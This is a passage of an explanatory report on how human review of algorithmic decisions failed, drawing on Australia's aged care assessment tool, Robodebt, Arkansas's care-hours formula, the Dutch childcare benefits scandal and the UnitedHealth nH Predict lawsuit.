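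The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. This power would be broader than the referral route and, unlike the power in the Senate bill as reported, would not be limited to results that are too low. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its plans for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of that year.

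The Ombudsman found that staff lacked authority and that the public lacked an explanation, but did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people received a wrong result. The investigation therefore did not establish how much harm resulted.

The Senate's inquiry covers much more than the tool. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) lists fees, prices, hardship assistance and remote areas among its terms of reference, and does not mention the algorithm. The committee's reporting date was 24 November 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) names flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the problems that can undermine the aim of helping people to stay at home. An older person may go without help because of any of these problems,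 and an override would fix only those caused by the tool.

### What investigators can learn from failures

Inquiries and lawsuits can bring out facts that researchers rarely get, because officials have to answer questions, and agencies and companies may have to hand over emails, manuals and targets. These cases are therefore good evidence of how human review fails. The Australian documents show who could correct the system, what the department told them about doing so, and when that changed.

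Inquiries and lawsuits are poor evidence of how often staff are unable to correct a system, because people investigate systems that have already caused trouble, not offices where a caseworker phones the employer and clears the flag. Suppose 1,000 agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people, and 50 of them prevent staff from correcting mistakes. If complaints lead to ten inquiries, all into agencies among those 50, someone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that agencies always prevent staff from correcting mistakes, although only 5% do.

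A single case cannot establish that better review would have prevented the harm. The systems used by Arkansas, the Netherlands, Australia's welfare agency and an American insurer each blocked correction at a different point, and in some of these cases something besides the review also went wrong.

### Arkansas: a formula in place of a nurse's judgment

Arkansas offers the closest parallel to the Australian tool. The state pays for carers to help disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours of care. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm. Nurses still visited and asked questions, but the algorithm sorted people into groups that determined their hours.

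Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of care a week. In 2016, after the nurse entered Dobbs's answers, the software cut her care to 32 hours a week. Her needs had not changed, and the nurse could not restore the hours.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people who had lost care. The litigation revealed that the software did not account properly for some conditions, including cerebral palsy. A nurse who had spent an hour with Dobbs could see that 32 hours of care was too few, but she would have had no way to find the coding error behind the figure and no power to correct for it even if she had found it.

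The state defended the formula as more objective than nurses, whose decisions had varied. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The errors came out in evidence, but the courts did not decide whether nurses or formulas make better decisions. A state that followed the correct steps could lawfully have replaced the nurses' judgment with a better formula.

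### Robodebt: staff outside the decision

Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that an independent member of parliament asked the minister, Rae, in February 2026 whether the aged care reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". The phrase refers to Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments.

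The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She has no income in the 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each, so she is given a debt for money she was entitled to.

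Before the scheme, compliance staff looked into such differences themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work, and some had to find records that were years old. Early press reports described people whose wages the system had counted twice because the tax office listed their employer under a different name. The invented claimant with the renamed employer would have been one of them, and no caseworker would have had to look at her file before the debt notice went out.

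Some staff objected to the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the later royal commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that it was unfair to the people it pursued. Her warnings did not stop it, and the agency had no procedure for changing how it calculated debts when an officer objected.

In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), the commissioner found after public hearings that the scheme had no proper legal basis and that officials had used dishonesty and collusion to conceal this. She was also dismayed that outside bodies, including a tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, had done nothing effective to stop it. Her findings place most of the responsibility well above frontline staff. Letting compliance officers override the system might have spared many people, but income averaging would still have been unlawful.

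The commission's recommendations have become a standard for later systems. In a report on aged care, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with two of them. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

### Dutch childcare benefits: flags without reasons

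The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

An official in that position can look for a mistake but cannot judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. If she had known that the applicant's lack of Dutch nationality was one factor, she might have given the score less weight. The Dutch data protection authority formally found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The account of the missing reasons, however, comes from Amnesty, a campaigning organisation.

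Better explanations would have removed only part of the problem. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had done parents "unprecedented injustice". One cause was an all-or-nothing approach, long accepted by the highest administrative court, under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, which did not depend on the risk model. An official with a full explanation of the risk score could still have found a small error and, following the rules, demanded a repayment that ruined the family.

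### UnitedHealth: allegations about a target

The case against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns staff who could depart from a program's prediction but were held accountable for doing so. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, down from an earlier target of 3%.

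For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so applying such a target to each patient would leave a reviewer almost no discretion. If the target applied to her average, she could give one patient an extra week only if others left earlier. She would then have a limited total of days to allocate, much like the limited number of overrides in Pokharel's model, except that days one patient did not use could go to another.

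The families of two patients who had died sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota in the same month. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgment and knew that more than 90% of its denials were wrong. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients are likely to have unusually strong cases or determined relatives. If the figures are right, they are a reason to investigate the denials that were not appealed, but they do not show that 90% of those were wrong.

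UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that nH Predict is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that the company's decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Both accounts could be partly true, since a doctor might sign every denial while the staff who prepare the cases hesitate to recommend longer stays because they have a target to meet.

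In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The patients' policies had said that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke its promise if the program made them in practice. The ruling did not decide whether staff had been free to disagree with the program.
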